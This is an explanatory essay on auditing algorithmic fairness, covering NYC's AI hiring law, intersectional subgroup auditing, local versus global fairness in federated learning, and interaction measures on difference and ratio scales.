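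Enforcement of Local Law 144, New York City's AI hiring law, has been weak. In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible violations, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city has agreed to adopt most of the audit's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

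The responsible agency has since become tougher overall. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, and in autumn 2026 he set out a strategy for regulating AI that relies on enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a larger budget, more staff and a new data analysis division, and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. Levine's early priorities include algorithmic decisions, pricing and subscriptions, so it is unclear how much of this effort will go into hiring audits.

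### Subgroups nobody listed

Checking fourteen combinations of race and sex leaves out age, disability, pregnancy and every other attribute. Buyl and De Bie point out that companies can check only for biases they have already thought of. They quote a technology worker who said "you'll know if there's fairness issues if someone raises hell online".

The number of combinations also grows quickly with each new attribute, as the General Motors court feared. Ten yes-or-no attributes divide people into 1,024 full combinations. If subgroups can also leave some attributes unspecified, as "women over 50" does with race, there are 59,049 possible descriptions. With 18 attributes, there are 387 million such descriptions.

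Kearns and colleagues replace the list with a class of rules. Each rule g takes a person's protected attributes and returns 1 if the person belongs to the subgroup and 0 if not. One possible class contains every combination of attribute values. Another contains every points system, in which each attribute adds or subtracts some points and people above a cutoff are members. For demographic parity, a classifier satisfies their definition if

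α(g) × β(g) ≤ γ for every rule g in the class.

Here α(g) is the subgroup's share of the population, β(g) is the absolute difference between the subgroup's acceptance rate and the overall acceptance rate, and γ is the tolerance the auditor chooses. The product α(g) × β(g) can be called the subgroup's weighted gap. In the race and sex example, Black women make up 0.25 of the population and their acceptance rate is 0.5 below the overall rate, so their weighted gap is 0.125. The weighted gap for women as a whole is zero. The largest possible weighted gap is 0.25, which occurs only if the classifier accepts half the population and the subgroup consists of exactly the people accepted or the people refused.

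In the matching definition for false positive rates, β(g) is the difference in those rates, and α(g) is the share of the population who belong to the subgroup and should get a refusal. The definition for false negative rates is analogous, so the two together cover both halves of equalised odds.

An auditor needs only the protected attributes, the decisions and, for error rates, the true outcomes. The classifier may use other data that the auditor never sees or doesn't know about.

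### Why auditing is as hard as learning

An auditor cannot feasibly check every rule in a large class, so they need a faster way to find the rule with the largest weighted gap. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, a well-known problem in machine learning.

Suppose a lender approves 500 of 1,000 applicants, and one subgroup of 200 people gets 160 of the approvals. The subgroup makes up 0.2 of the applicants, and its approval rate of 0.8 is 0.3 above the overall rate, so its weighted gap is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. Suppose we then guess that the lender approved every member of the subgroup and refused everyone else. The guess is right for the 160 members who were approved and for the 460 other applicants who were refused. That is 620 of the 1,000 applicants, or 62%, while tossing a coin would be right for 50%.

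For any lender that approves half its applicants, the accuracy of such a guess is exactly

½ + 2 × share × (subgroup's approval rate − overall approval rate).

In the example, the accuracy is 0.5 + 2 × 0.06 = 0.62. If the subgroup's rate is below the overall rate, the accuracy is below one half, and swapping the two guesses raises it above one half by the same amount. A subgroup with a large weighted gap therefore gives a rule that predicts the lender's decisions from protected attributes alone. Conversely, any rule that predicts the decisions better than chance defines a subgroup with a gap. An auditor who wants to find the worst-treated subgroup can label each applicant with the decision they received and search the class for the rule that best predicts the labels.

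Weak agnostic learning is "agnostic" because it doesn't assume that any rule in the class predicts the labels perfectly. It is "weak" because the learner doesn't have to find the best rule. If some rule in the class beats a coin toss by a margin ε, the learner must find one that beats it by a smaller margin ε′. The theorem has the same structure. If some subgroup's disparity exceeds the tolerance γ, the auditor's algorithm must find a subgroup whose disparity exceeds a lower threshold.

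This search needs two adjustments to be usable on real systems. If a lender approves only 10% of applicants, guessing "refused" for everyone is 90% accurate but identifies no subgroup. The auditor can fix this by counting the two kinds of wrong guess differently, which is called cost-sensitive classification and is what Kearns and colleagues use in their own algorithms. The second adjustment is for false positive rates, where the auditor runs the same search on only the people who should have been refused.

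The equivalence is bad news in theory. Researchers had already shown that agnostic learning is intractable for many simple classes of rules, including combinations of yes-or-no attributes and points systems. Auditing inherits this. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, there are populations on which no algorithm can reliably find an unfairly treated subgroup in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The amount of data is a much smaller obstacle. Kearns and colleagues note that the sample needed to estimate the rates of all the combinations grows only in proportion to the number of attributes. (This is for errors of a fixed size in the weighted gaps. Estimating the rate inside a tiny subgroup takes far more.)

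The same equivalence also explains why auditing often works. The hardness results concern the worst possible data. Methods such as logistic regression and boosting have no guarantee of success on such data, but people use them every day to train accurate classifiers. Because the equivalence holds separately for each dataset, a method that learns to predict the decisions in a particular lender's records also finds the mistreated subgroup in those records. Kearns and colleagues used ordinary linear regression in this way on a dataset about crime in US communities, with 18 protected attributes and a subgroup defined by every possible points system.

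If a search finds a disparity in a subgroup, anyone can check it by counting the subgroup's members and their approvals. An auditor should not treat a search that finds nothing as proof that no disparity exists, because the method may have missed one.

### The cost of weighting by size

Multiplying each gap by the subgroup's share of applicants makes even large gaps in small subgroups look small. If 1% of applicants have an approval rate 50 percentage points below the overall rate, their weighted gap is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. A subgroup containing half of all applicants, with a rate 1 point below the overall rate, would have the same weighted gap. Among 100,000 applicants, either subgroup would get 500 fewer approvals than it would at the overall rate, but the drop in each member's chance of a loan is 50 times larger in the small subgroup.

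The choice of γ therefore sets a size below which a subgroup passes even if the lender refuses all its members. If the lender approves half of all applicants and γ is 0.01, that limit is 2% of applicants. If the lender approves only 10%, the limit rises to 10% of applicants, because refusing everyone in a subgroup then produces a gap of only 10 percentage points. For many selective employers, Black women as a group would fall below that limit.

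Kearns and colleagues defend the weighting on statistical grounds, since nobody can estimate the rate of a very small subgroup accurately. But accuracy depends on the number of people in the subgroup, not their share of the data. One per cent of applicants is ten people in a dataset of a thousand and ten thousand in a dataset of a million. An auditor with a lot of data can instead set a minimum subgroup size and report the unweighted gap for every subgroup above it. The weighted gap is still useful for judging how many people a disparity affects.

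### Two later search methods

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, start from two sets of people and look for the subgroup whose share differs most between them:

maximum subgroup discrepancy = the largest value, over all subgroups S, of |share of S in the first set − share of S in the second set|.

The two sets being compared might be a model's training data and the national census, which would show who is over- or underrepresented in the training data, or the people a classifier accepted and those it refused. A subgroup is any combination of values of one or more protected attributes, such as "Black women", rather than a group defined by a weighted score. Němeček and colleagues prefer these subgroups because they are easier to interpret, which seems right. If an auditor reports that a lender mistreats people for whom a weighted sum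 of 18 attributes exceeds 3.7, people won't know whether they belong to that group.

For accepted and refused people, their measure is closely related to the one in Kearns and colleagues' work, although they present it as conceptually different. If b is the overall acceptance rate, the difference between a subgroup's share of the accepted and its share of the refused is its weighted gap divided by b × (1 − b). Suppose a classifier accepts half of all applicants and refuses every member of a subgroup that makes up 1% of them. The subgroup is 2% of the refused and 0% of the accepted, a difference of 0.02, which equals its weighted gap of 0.005 divided by 0.25. With the same class of subgroups, both measures identify the same one as the worst treated and discount small subgroups to the same degree.

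The main advance by Němeček and colleagues is the search itself, which they write as a mixed-integer optimisation problem, in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. A yes-or-no variable for each attribute value records whether the value is part of the subgroup's description, and another variable for each person records whether they are a member. Constraints force a person's variable to 0 if they lack any required value and to 1 if they have them all. A further constraint requires at least ten members. The software maximises the difference in shares and can prove, without listing every subgroup, that it has found the one with the largest difference.

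They tested this on ten datasets from the 2018 US census surveys, with up to 380,000 people and 14 protected attributes. The largest had more than five billion possible subgroups. The software nearly always found the provably worst one within ten minutes, and failed in only 13 runs, on three datasets with many people and many attributes. This is consistent with the hardness result, which allows a search to be fast on most data and very slow on some. None of the datasets came from a real decision system. They compared, for example, people who earned more than $50,000 with people who earned less, or residents of Hawaii with residents of Maine.

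They also prove that the sample needed for a given accuracy grows only in proportion to the number of attributes, whereas it grows exponentially for several older measures of the distance between datasets. The guarantee is still loose. With 14 yes-or-no attributes and 10,000 people in each set, the true discrepancy could be up to 16 percentage points higher than the measured one, at 95% confidence. Reducing that to 1 point would take about 2.6 million people in each set. In the tests, the estimates stabilised with far fewer people.

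Neither method looks for subgroups in which a gap changes direction, but ExDis, a program that Blau, Fariha and colleagues (2025) present in *Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends*, does. The user names two groups and an outcome, and the program searches for subpopulations where the gap between the groups is larger than usual or reversed. It starts with subpopulations defined by a single value, such as "divorced", and discards any with less than 5% of the data. It then combines the rest two at a time, three at a time and so on. Because a combination can't have more members than any of its components, the program can skip every combination that includes a discarded subpopulation.

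In a US health survey of 13,528 people, men were less likely than others to say they often felt nervous. (The paper gives the rates as 37% and 45% in one place and as 41.6% and 46.9% in another.) But among divorced people aged 51 to 63 whose doctors had told them to exercise, men were more likely to say so, at 47% compared with 43% of others. In census data, the program found that manual workers were 13 percentage points less likely than the whole population to have health insurance, and that the gap grew to 19 points among people born outside the United States.

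Because the 5% minimum is separate from the gap, the gap in a subpopulation with 6% of the data is not shrunk to almost nothing, but the program never examines subpopulations below 5%. For each subpopulation it does examine, it looks for a factor, such as smoking, that seems to affect the two groups differently, and it ranks the subpopulation by the size of that difference rather than by the gap. This requires the user to supply a diagram of what causes what, and the rankings are only as reliable as the diagram. An auditor who just wants to know where a classifier's error rates are unusual could use DivExplorer, an earlier program that Blau and colleagues compare with theirs. It finds subgroups whose false positive rate, for example, is far from the rate in the whole dataset.

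A reversal found by searching also needs more evidence than a predicted one. In a subpopulation at the 5% minimum, with about 340 men and 340 others, chance alone would often produce a 4-point difference, and the program examines many subpopulations before it reports a few.

### The people a classifier misjudges

One objection to searching through billions of subgroups is that auditors may always find a disparity. Every imperfect classifier is wrong about somebody, and an auditor could gather those people afterwards and call them a subgroup. For example, the bank with 8,000 mortgage applications refused 660 people who would have repaid. As a subgroup, they have a true positive rate of zero, compared with 70% for all good borrowers. Kearns and colleagues raise this objection and agree that nobody can demand equal rates for every possible set of people.

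They restrict which sets count as subgroups. A subgroup must have a description based on protected attributes, drawn from a class of rules that the auditor chose before looking at the errors. Normally, no such description will pick out only the 660 refused borrowers. Any short description that covers many of them, such as "women under 30", will also cover good borrowers whom the bank approved. If a short description did fit the 660 and no other good borrowers, the bank would be refusing good borrowers along the lines of a protected attribute, which is what the audit is meant to find.

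The class must also have a limited VC dimension, which is the largest number of people that its rules can divide into members and non-members in every possible way. Without a limit, some rule will single out the misjudged people in any dataset, however the errors arose. Kearns and colleagues prove that if the VC dimension is small compared with the number of people in the data, the weighted gaps in the sample are close to the true ones for all the subgroups at once. They criticise an earlier method by Zhang and Neill, which searches all possible subgroups, for lacking this guarantee.

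The opposite extreme is to treat every individual as a subgroup. In 2016, Joseph and colleagues proposed a standard of this kind that forbids a classifier from favouring a less qualified person over a more qualified one. This gives each person a much stronger guarantee, but unlike checks on subgroups with simple descriptions, it requires the auditor to make assumptions about how qualifications relate to outcomes.

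An auditor can apply the same reasoning without any theory by splitting the records in half at random, searching for subgroups in one half and measuring their gaps in the other. A subgroup that is only a list of misjudged people from the first half has no members in the second, so there is no gap to measure there. If the bank really refuses women under 30 who are good borrowers, the gap will appear again in the second half.

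## Comparing fairness at each site with fairness overall

An auditor who has a lender's whole dataset can calculate both the overall gap and the gap at each branch. But sometimes nobody has the whole dataset, for example when several banks want to train one lending model together but can't share their customers' files with each other.

Federated learning makes this possible. A central server sends every bank, called a client, the same starting model. Each bank trains its copy on its own records and returns only the parameters, the numbers that determine the model's decisions. The server averages the parameters and sends the result back, and the cycle repeats until the model performs well enough. The basic version is called FedAvg.

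Each client, such as a bank or hospital, can measure the gap in its own data, but none can measure the overall gap alone. A model is locally fair if the groups have equal rates at every client, and globally fair if they have equal rates across all the clients' data combined. Each client is one part of the data, so local fairness means that every within-part gap is zero. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *FedFACT*, argue that a hospital network needs both kinds of fairness, because each hospital uses the model on its own patients and has its own legal duties. Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning*, say that US law requires both, but the source they cite is a 2022 House bill.

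Local fairness differs from "site fairness", which *FairFedMed* (2025) defines as consistent accuracy across institutions. A model could be equally accurate at every hospital and still miss illness more often in women than in men at each one.

### Measuring disparity in bits

Hamman and Dutta (2023), in *Demystifying Local & Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning*, measure both kinds of unfairness with mutual information. They write Z for a person's protected group and S for the site. Mutual information is based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

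H(Z) = −Σ P(Z=z) × log₂ P(Z=z).

If half of a bank's applicants are men and half are women, the entropy of an applicant's sex is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. If 90% are women, it is only 0.469 bits, because guessing "woman" is usually right. Mutual information is the average drop in entropy from learning something else, in this case the bank's decision:

global disparity = I(Z;Ŷ) = H(Z) − H(Z|Ŷ).

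H(Z|Ŷ) is the average uncertainty about a person's group that remains once the decision is known. If the bank approves men and women at the same rate, knowing the decision does not reduce uncertainty about an applicant's sex, and the global disparity is zero. Any difference in the rates makes it positive, so global disparity is zero exactly when demographic parity holds.

For local disparity, the same calculation is done at each site and the results are averaged, with each site weighted by its share of all the people:

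local disparity = I(Z;Ŷ|S) = Σ P(S=s) × I(Z;Ŷ|S=s).

Mutual information is never negative, so a gap favouring men at one site can't offset a gap favouring women at another. Local disparity is zero only if every site has demographic parity. However, a small site with a very large gap adds little to the average.

Bits are hard to interpret as a difference in approval rates. Hamman and Dutta prove that

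overall gap ≤ √(I(Z;Ŷ)/2) / (2α(1 − α)),

where α is one group's share of the population. The bound is tightest with mutual information in natural units, which means multiplying the number of bits by 0.693. If a third of the people are women, a global disparity of 0.036 bits allows a gap of up to 25 percentage points. A number that looks negligible in bits can therefore be a serious disparity.

Equalised odds also conditions on the true outcome Y, so global disparity is I(Z;Ŷ|Y) and local disparity is I(Z;Ŷ|Y,S). The two-branch lender whose error-rate gaps cancelled has a global disparity of zero and a local disparity of 0.15 bits. The gap at each branch was 40 points among both good and bad borrowers, but this amounts to 0.18 bits among the good borrowers and 0.12 among the bad ones, because a gap of a given size carries more information when the rates are close to 0% or 100%.

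### Unique, redundant and masked disparity

Partial information decomposition is a way of splitting up what two sources reveal about a third thing. Some information is in one source only. Some is in both, as when a person's postcode and county each hint at their race. Some appears only when the sources are combined. Hamman and Dutta apply this to what the decision and the site reveal about a person's group, and get two equations:

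global disparity = unique disparity + redundant disparity

local disparity = unique disparity + masked disparity.

They illustrate the three components with two clients that handle loan applications from equal numbers of men and women.

| Example | Who applies where | Who gets a loan | Global disparity | Local disparity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unique | Men and women spread evenly | All men, no women | 1 bit | 1 bit |
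| Redundant | First client 90% women, second 90% men | Nobody at the first, everybody at the second | 0.53 bits | 0 |
| Masked | Men and women spread evenly | Only men at the first, only women at the second | 0 | 1 bit |

The 0.53 can be checked by hand. Suppose each client has 100 applicants, so there are 100 men and 100 women in total, and the entropy of sex is 1 bit. The clients approve 90 men and 10 women, and refuse 10 men and 90 women. In either group the remaining entropy is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, so knowing the decision removes 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Overall, 90% of men and 10% of women get a loan, even though each client treats its own male and female applicants identically.

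Real systems usually mix these patterns, so the method needs a rule for dividing the totals. Imagine moving approvals between sites while keeping each group's overall approval rate and its number of applicants at each site. The unique disparity is the lowest local disparity that any such rearrangement could achieve:

unique disparity = minimum over Q of I_Q(Z;Ŷ|S),

where Q stands for one of the possible arrangements. Subtracting it from the global disparity gives the redundant disparity, and subtracting it from the local disparity gives the masked disparity.

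In the masked example, each client could approve half its men and half its women without changing the overall rates. That would bring the local disparity to zero, so the unique disparity is zero and the whole bit of local disparity is masked. In the unique example, every man has a loan and no woman does, so no client could change its approvals without changing the overall rates.

None of the three components can be negative. The actual arrangement is one of those compared, so the minimum can't exceed the actual local disparity. Another of the arrangements compared gives each group its overall approval rate at every site. Hamman and Dutta show that the local disparity in that arrangement is never higher than the global disparity, so the minimum can't exceed the global disparity either.

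### When one kind of fairness guarantees the other

The two equations imply that if local disparity is zero, unique and masked disparity are both zero, and the global disparity equals the redundant disparity. Making every site fair therefore can't make the whole system fair while any redundant disparity remains. Hamman and Dutta give the example of one hospital that treats mainly white patients and another that treats mainly Black patients. This result limits methods such as the one in *A Post-Processing-Based Fair Federated Learning Framework* (Zhou and Goel, 2025), in which the clients train a model together and then each corrects it using only its own data.

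If the global disparity is zero, the local disparity equals the masked disparity, so a model that passes the overall test is still unfair at some site if the masked disparity is above zero.

As with a lender's branches, local fairness guarantees global fairness if the groups are spread evenly over the sites. The redundant disparity cannot exceed I(Z;S), the information that a person's site gives about their group, which is zero when the spread is even. Global fairness still does not guarantee local fairness, since men and women are also evenly spread in the masked example.

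A federation usually can't choose who lives near which hospital, so Hamman and Dutta look for a condition on the decisions instead. Having the same approval rate at every site doesn't always remove redundant disparity, but it does if the masked disparity is also zero. Equal approval rates may also make the model less accurate if the true repayment rates differ between sites.

Their last theorem says that local disparity is always lower than global disparity if and only if masked disparity is zero. The "if" part is right, provided "lower" includes "equal". The "only if" part is wrong, and one of their own experiments is a counterexample, with a local disparity of 0.0262 bits, a global disparity of 0.0342 and a masked disparity of 0.0262. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the correct condition:

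global disparity − local disparity = redundant disparity − masked disparity.

Local disparity is therefore lower than global disparity whenever masked disparity is lower than redundant disparity. An auditor can calculate the left-hand side from counts of people and approvals, without doing the decomposition.

### Experiments on census data

Hamman and Dutta tested the decomposition on the Adult dataset, which comes from the 1994 US census and is about one-third women. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They split the data between two simulated clients in three ways and trained a small neural network with FedAvg, then trained it again with a penalty at each client for unequal prediction rates between men and women.

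| How the data were divided | Global | Local | Unique | Redundant | Masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | 0.0359 | 0.0359 | 0.0359 | 0 | 0 |
| At random, with penalty | 0.0062 | 0.0062 | 0.0062 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly by sex | 0.0431 | 0.0014 | 0 | 0.0431 | 0.0014 |
| Mostly by sex, with penalty | 0.0626 | 0.0110 | 0 | 0.0626 | 0.0110 |
| By sex and income | 0.0317 | 0.1761 | 0 | 0.0317 | 0.1761 |
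| By sex and income, with penalty | 0.0418 | 0.0935 | 0.0053 | 0.0365 | 0.0882 |

In the division by sex and income, one client received mainly high-earning men and low-earning women, and the other received mainly low-earning men and high-earning women. This division produces a large masked disparity, but it requires sorting people by the outcome the model is meant to predict. Real banks and hospitals are unlikely to have data split this sharply.

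The penalty worked well when the data were divided at random. When the clients differed by sex, it increased both global and local disparity. Hamman and Dutta say the penalty also made disparities worse in the third case, but their figures show local disparity falling by almost half while global disparity rose. The table gives no margins of error, so some of the smaller changes could be noise.

Another experiment varied how women were divided between two equal-sized clients. With 33% women at both, all of the model's disparity (0.0340 bits) was unique. With 50% at one client and about 16% at the other, global and local disparity were not much higher, at 0.0413 and 0.0368 bits, but unique disparity fell to 0.0023 bits. Almost all the global disparity was now redundant, and almost all the local disparity was masked.

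The pattern was similar with ten clients. An even spread gave 0.0376 bits of unique disparity and no redundant or masked disparity. The most uneven of the four versions gave 0.0107 bits of unique disparity, 0.0289 of redundant and 0.0270 of masked. With five clients, Hamman and Dutta found it difficult to produce purely redundant or purely masked disparity because of the proportions of high and low earners in the data.

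A further calculation gives the highest accuracy any model could reach under set limits on global and local disparity. It uses only the joint distribution of group, site and true outcome. In a synthetic dataset with two sites, one 90% women and the other 90% men, no model with zero disparity both globally and locally could be more than 64% accurate.

### What the labels can hide

The four versions of the two-branch lender show how this decomposition differs from the split into within-part and composition terms. The values below are in bits.

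| Version | Overall approval (A/B) | Global | Local | Unique | Redundant | Masked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancellation | 60% / 60% | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Composition only | 72% / 48% | 0.044 | 0 | 0 | 0.044 | 0 |
| Reinforcement | 72% / 28% | 0.145 | 0.023 | 0 | 0.145 | 0.023 |
| Reversal | 52% / 48% | 0.001 | 0.022 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.022 |

In the reinforcement version, both branches favour A, so their gaps don't offset each other. Surprisingly, the decomposition still counts all of the local disparity as masked and none of it as unique, because the imagined rearrangement can remove both local gaps without changing the overall rates. If North approved 87% of everyone and South approved 13%, neither branch would have a gap, and the overall rates would still be 72% and 28%. Zero unique disparity therefore means only that the groups' different use of the branches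 could account for the whole overall gap, not that it does.

This probably also explains why unique disparity almost vanished in the experiment when the sexes were spread less evenly. An uneven spread alone makes more rearrangements possible, so the model need not have started favouring men at one client and women at the other.

Mutual information also has no sign. The reinforcement and reversal versions have almost the same local disparity, but the branches favour group A in one version and group B in the other. An auditor can't tell from mutual information alone which group is worse off, and so should also report the signed gap at each site.

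The division into components also depends on which definition is used. Hamman and Dutta use one that Bertschinger and colleagues published in 2014, but information theorists have proposed others. Changing the definition can move disparity between components but leaves the global and local totals unchanged. The decomposition also requires estimating how often every combination of group, decision and site occurs, and then searching for the best rearrangement. Both steps get harder with more sites and groups.

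### Results from more sites

Later studies mostly measure local and global fairness as ordinary gaps in rates between groups. Duan and colleagues treated the 50 US states as clients and trained a model to predict who has public health insurance. Among people who had it, the model's true positive rates for white and non-white people differed by 6.2 percentage points overall and by an average of 10.3 points within states. Requiring only global fairness reduced the overall gap to 0.1 points but raised the average gap within states to 16.3. Requiring both global and local fairness reduced the overall gap to 0.1 points and the average gap within states to 4.1, while accuracy fell from 77.8% to 76.4%.

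The conflict was weaker in the other tests. On about 10,000 images of skin lesions, with patients divided into five age groups, requiring only global fairness also reduced the average local gap between the sexes, from 42 points to 24. Requiring both global and local fairness reduced it to 11 points, but accuracy fell from 75.4% to 69.4%.

How evenly the groups are spread across sites matters in practice, as the theorems suggest. In *LoGoFair*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) divided the Adult data among five clients and compared existing methods. When the sexes were unevenly spread, a method aimed at local fairness left a gap of 8 points at the worst client and 15 overall, while a method aimed at global fairness left 12 at the worst client and 8 overall. When the spread was nearly even, the local method left 6 points at the worst client and 9 overall, and the global method left 9 and 8.

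The choice between equally good models can affect fairness more at some sites than at others. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) compares 50 models with nearly the same overall performance on data from five clients. The range of their demographic parity gaps varies from client to client, so a choice of model that seems harmless overall could be bad for a particular client.

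### Evidence from hospitals and lenders

All of these experiments used simulated sites. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) also simulated sites in *FairFML*, but used real records of 7,425 cardiac arrests in North America. They had no suitable partners for a real federation, so they divided the patients by race or age into four or six artificial hospitals. Their method improved measures of fairness between men and women by up to 65%, averaged over the sites, but we don't yet know whether it would work as well between actual hospitals.

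Patient demographics can differ enough between hospitals for local and global fairness to diverge. In *Ensemble learning to enhance accurate identification of patients with glaucoma*, 21% of the glaucoma patients at one US site were Black and 6.6% were Asian. At the other site, fewer than 3% were Black and 34% were Asian. Any difference in how well a model worked at the two sites would contribute to an overall gap between Black and Asian patients, even if the model worked equally well for both groups within each site.

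*Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* reports that a lung cancer model had a true positive rate of 96% at one centre and 63% at another, with no statistically significant difference between the sexes. An auditor who compared only men and women would have missed the 33-point difference between centres.

Medical research on federated learning often uses "fairness" to mean equal treatment of institutions. Of the 38 studies that *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* reviews, 19 addressed whether the model performed equally well for each institution. A 2026 review, *Federated learning for cardiovascular disease prediction*, found that formal fairness assessments were still uncommon in its field and warned that federation makes central auditing harder. Evidence from lending is scarcer. *FedIncome* (2026) examines how the benefit of joining a federation depends on the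 size of a client's dataset, so it concerns fairness between lenders rather than between their borrowers.

An audit of local fairness also needs enough people from each group at each site. *Evaluating large language models for assessment of psychosis risk* compares demographic parity and equalised odds across five ethnic categories and, separately, across 19 clinical sites. Many margins of error are already wide, probably because some of the groups are small. Checking every ethnic category at every site would divide the same patients into 95 groups.

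## Measuring whether disparities interact

An auditor who has a rate for every subgroup can easily see which one fares worst, but finding out why is harder. A lender might penalise Black applicants and, separately, penalise women, so that Black women face both penalties. Or it might treat Black men and white women like everyone else and penalise only Black women. If two penalties add up, Black women can bring a race claim and a sex claim, and the lender can correct each rule separately. If the penalty applies only to the combination, neither claim fits well, which was the plaintiffs' difficulty in the General Motors case.

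### The interaction contrast

Let P11 be the approval rate of Black women, P10 of Black men, P01 of white women and P00 of white men. The first digit is 1 for Black applicants and the second is 1 for women. The interaction contrast is

P11 − P10 − P01 + P00.

Reordering the terms gives

(P11 − P10) − (P01 − P00),

which is the sex gap among Black people minus the sex gap among white people, with each gap measured as the women's rate minus the men's. Pairing the terms the other way gives the race gap among women minus the race gap among men, so the same number measures how far either gap depends on the other attribute. A contrast of zero means that the two disadvantages add up exactly.

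Suppose three lenders each have equal numbers of applicants from the four subgroups:

| Lender | White men | Black men | White women | Black women | Gap by sex | Gap by race | Largest difference | Contrast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Additive | 65% | 55% | 55% | 45% | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Penalty for Black women | 60% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 10 | 10 | 20 | −20 |
| Advantage for white men | 70% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 10 | 10 | 20 | +20 |

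An audit by sex, an audit by race and a worst-case score all give the same results for the three lenders. Yet the additive lender takes 10 points from Black applicants and another 10 from women, the penalty lender takes 20 points from Black women only, and the advantage lender gives white men 20 points more than everyone else. The advantage lender's positive contrast means that applicants who are either Black or women lose the full 20 points, and those who are both lose no more than that. It does not mean that the lender favours Black women.

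The gaps by sex and race don't capture this. With subgroups of equal size, the overall sex gap is the average of the sex gaps among Black and white people, while the contrast is the difference between those two gaps, which can't be calculated from their average. The worst-case score doesn't capture it either, because it uses only the highest and lowest rates. Here those belong to white men and Black women, and the lenders differ in where the rates for Black men and white women fall between them. For Kearns and colleagues' classifier that accepts only Black men and white women, the contrast is −200 points, the lowest possible value.

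An auditor therefore needs only the full table of subgroup rates. New York City's hiring audits already include this table for tools that select candidates, so a reader can compare the sex gap across racial categories, although each comparison is less precise than the rates it uses. For equalised odds, the same formula applies separately to true positive rates and false positive rates. Error rates can interact even when approval rates show no interaction, because base rates may differ between subgroups.

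A pattern of this kind appears in data from COMPAS, a US tool that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Germino, Moniz and Chawla (2025), in *Intersectional Divergence*, trained a model to predict the scores of 9,049 people. The model's average error barely differed by race overall, but it did differ by race among women. In a dataset on incomes, the racial gap in error was smaller among women than among men. In response, Germino and colleagues propose a measure that compares the best-predicted subgroup with the worst. This would reveal a disparity but not show whether it is an interaction.

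### Differences or ratios

The contrast subtracts rates, but an auditor could also divide them. On the ratio scale, the measure of interaction is

(P11 × P00) / (P10 × P01),

and 1 means no interaction. The choice matters a great deal. Suppose a lender approves 80% of white men, 40% of Black men, 40% of white women and 20% of Black women. Being Black costs men 40 points and women only 20, so the contrast is +20. But being Black halves the approval rate for both sexes, so on the ratio scale there is no interaction at all.

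Epidemiologists have long dealt with this problem, because they often need to know whether two causes of disease do extra harm together. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) uses the example of smoking and asbestos. The table adds the tutorial's smoking and asbestos figures, one of its invented examples, and the error rates of IBM's sex classifier to the lender's figures.

| | Neither | First only | Second only | Both | Difference scale | Ratio scale |
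| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loan approvals (Black, woman) | 80% | 40% | 40% | 20% | +20 | 1.00 |
| Lung cancer (smoker, asbestos) | 0.11% | 0.95% | 0.67% | 4.50% | +2.99 | 0.78 |
| IBM's errors (darker skin, woman) | 0.3% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 34.7% | +15.9 | 0.12 |
| Invented disease | 2% | 7% | 5% | 10% | 0 | 0.57 |

For lung cancer and for IBM, the two scales point in opposite directions. Darker skin raised IBM's error rate by 11.7 points among men and 27.6 points among women, but it multiplied the error rate by 40 among men and only by about 5 among women. (The factor of 40 is very imprecise, because the 0.3% error rate for lighter-skinned men represents a few mistakes at most.)

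VanderWeele and Knol point out that if both factors affect the outcome, they must interact on at least one of the additive and multiplicative scales. A claim that race and sex "interact" is therefore almost uninformative without the scale.

Their main argument for using differences is that they show how many people are affected. Suppose a drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in patients with one genotype and from 4% to 9% in patients with another. The ratio is higher for the first genotype (2.5 against 2.25), but 100 doses would cure three extra people with the first genotype and five with the second. Someone who allocated the drug by ratios would give it to the first group and cure fewer people. Similarly, if the lender in the table removed its racial gap for 100 Black men, it would make 40 more loans, compared with 20 more if it did so for 100 Black women.

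One argument for ratios is convenience. Logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, gives an interaction on a related scale, the ratio of odds, without extra work. A review of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals found only one that reported an interaction on the difference scale. Some evidence also suggests that ratios vary less from one study to another. Among 125 meta-analyses, the effect varied significantly between studies in 47% when researchers measured it as a difference and 35% when they used odds ratios, although the tests may have had more power to detect variation in differences. Ratios can also be better for identifying causes. When researchers compared relative risks, smoking stood out as a cause of lung cancer in particular, but it did not when they compared absolute risks. Employers have another reason to look at ratios, because the four-fifths rule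 compares rates by dividing one by the other.

On the ratio scale, the interaction can depend on whether an auditor counts approvals or refusals. This matters more for decisions than for diseases, because people might reasonably count either side of a decision. The lender in the table refuses 20%, 60%, 60% and 80% of the four subgroups. Its approvals have no interaction on the ratio scale, but its refusals have one of 0.44. On the difference scale, switching from approvals to refusals only changes the sign. This makes the difference scale the better default for an audit, though VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting both scales and the underlying rates, which takes almost no extra work.

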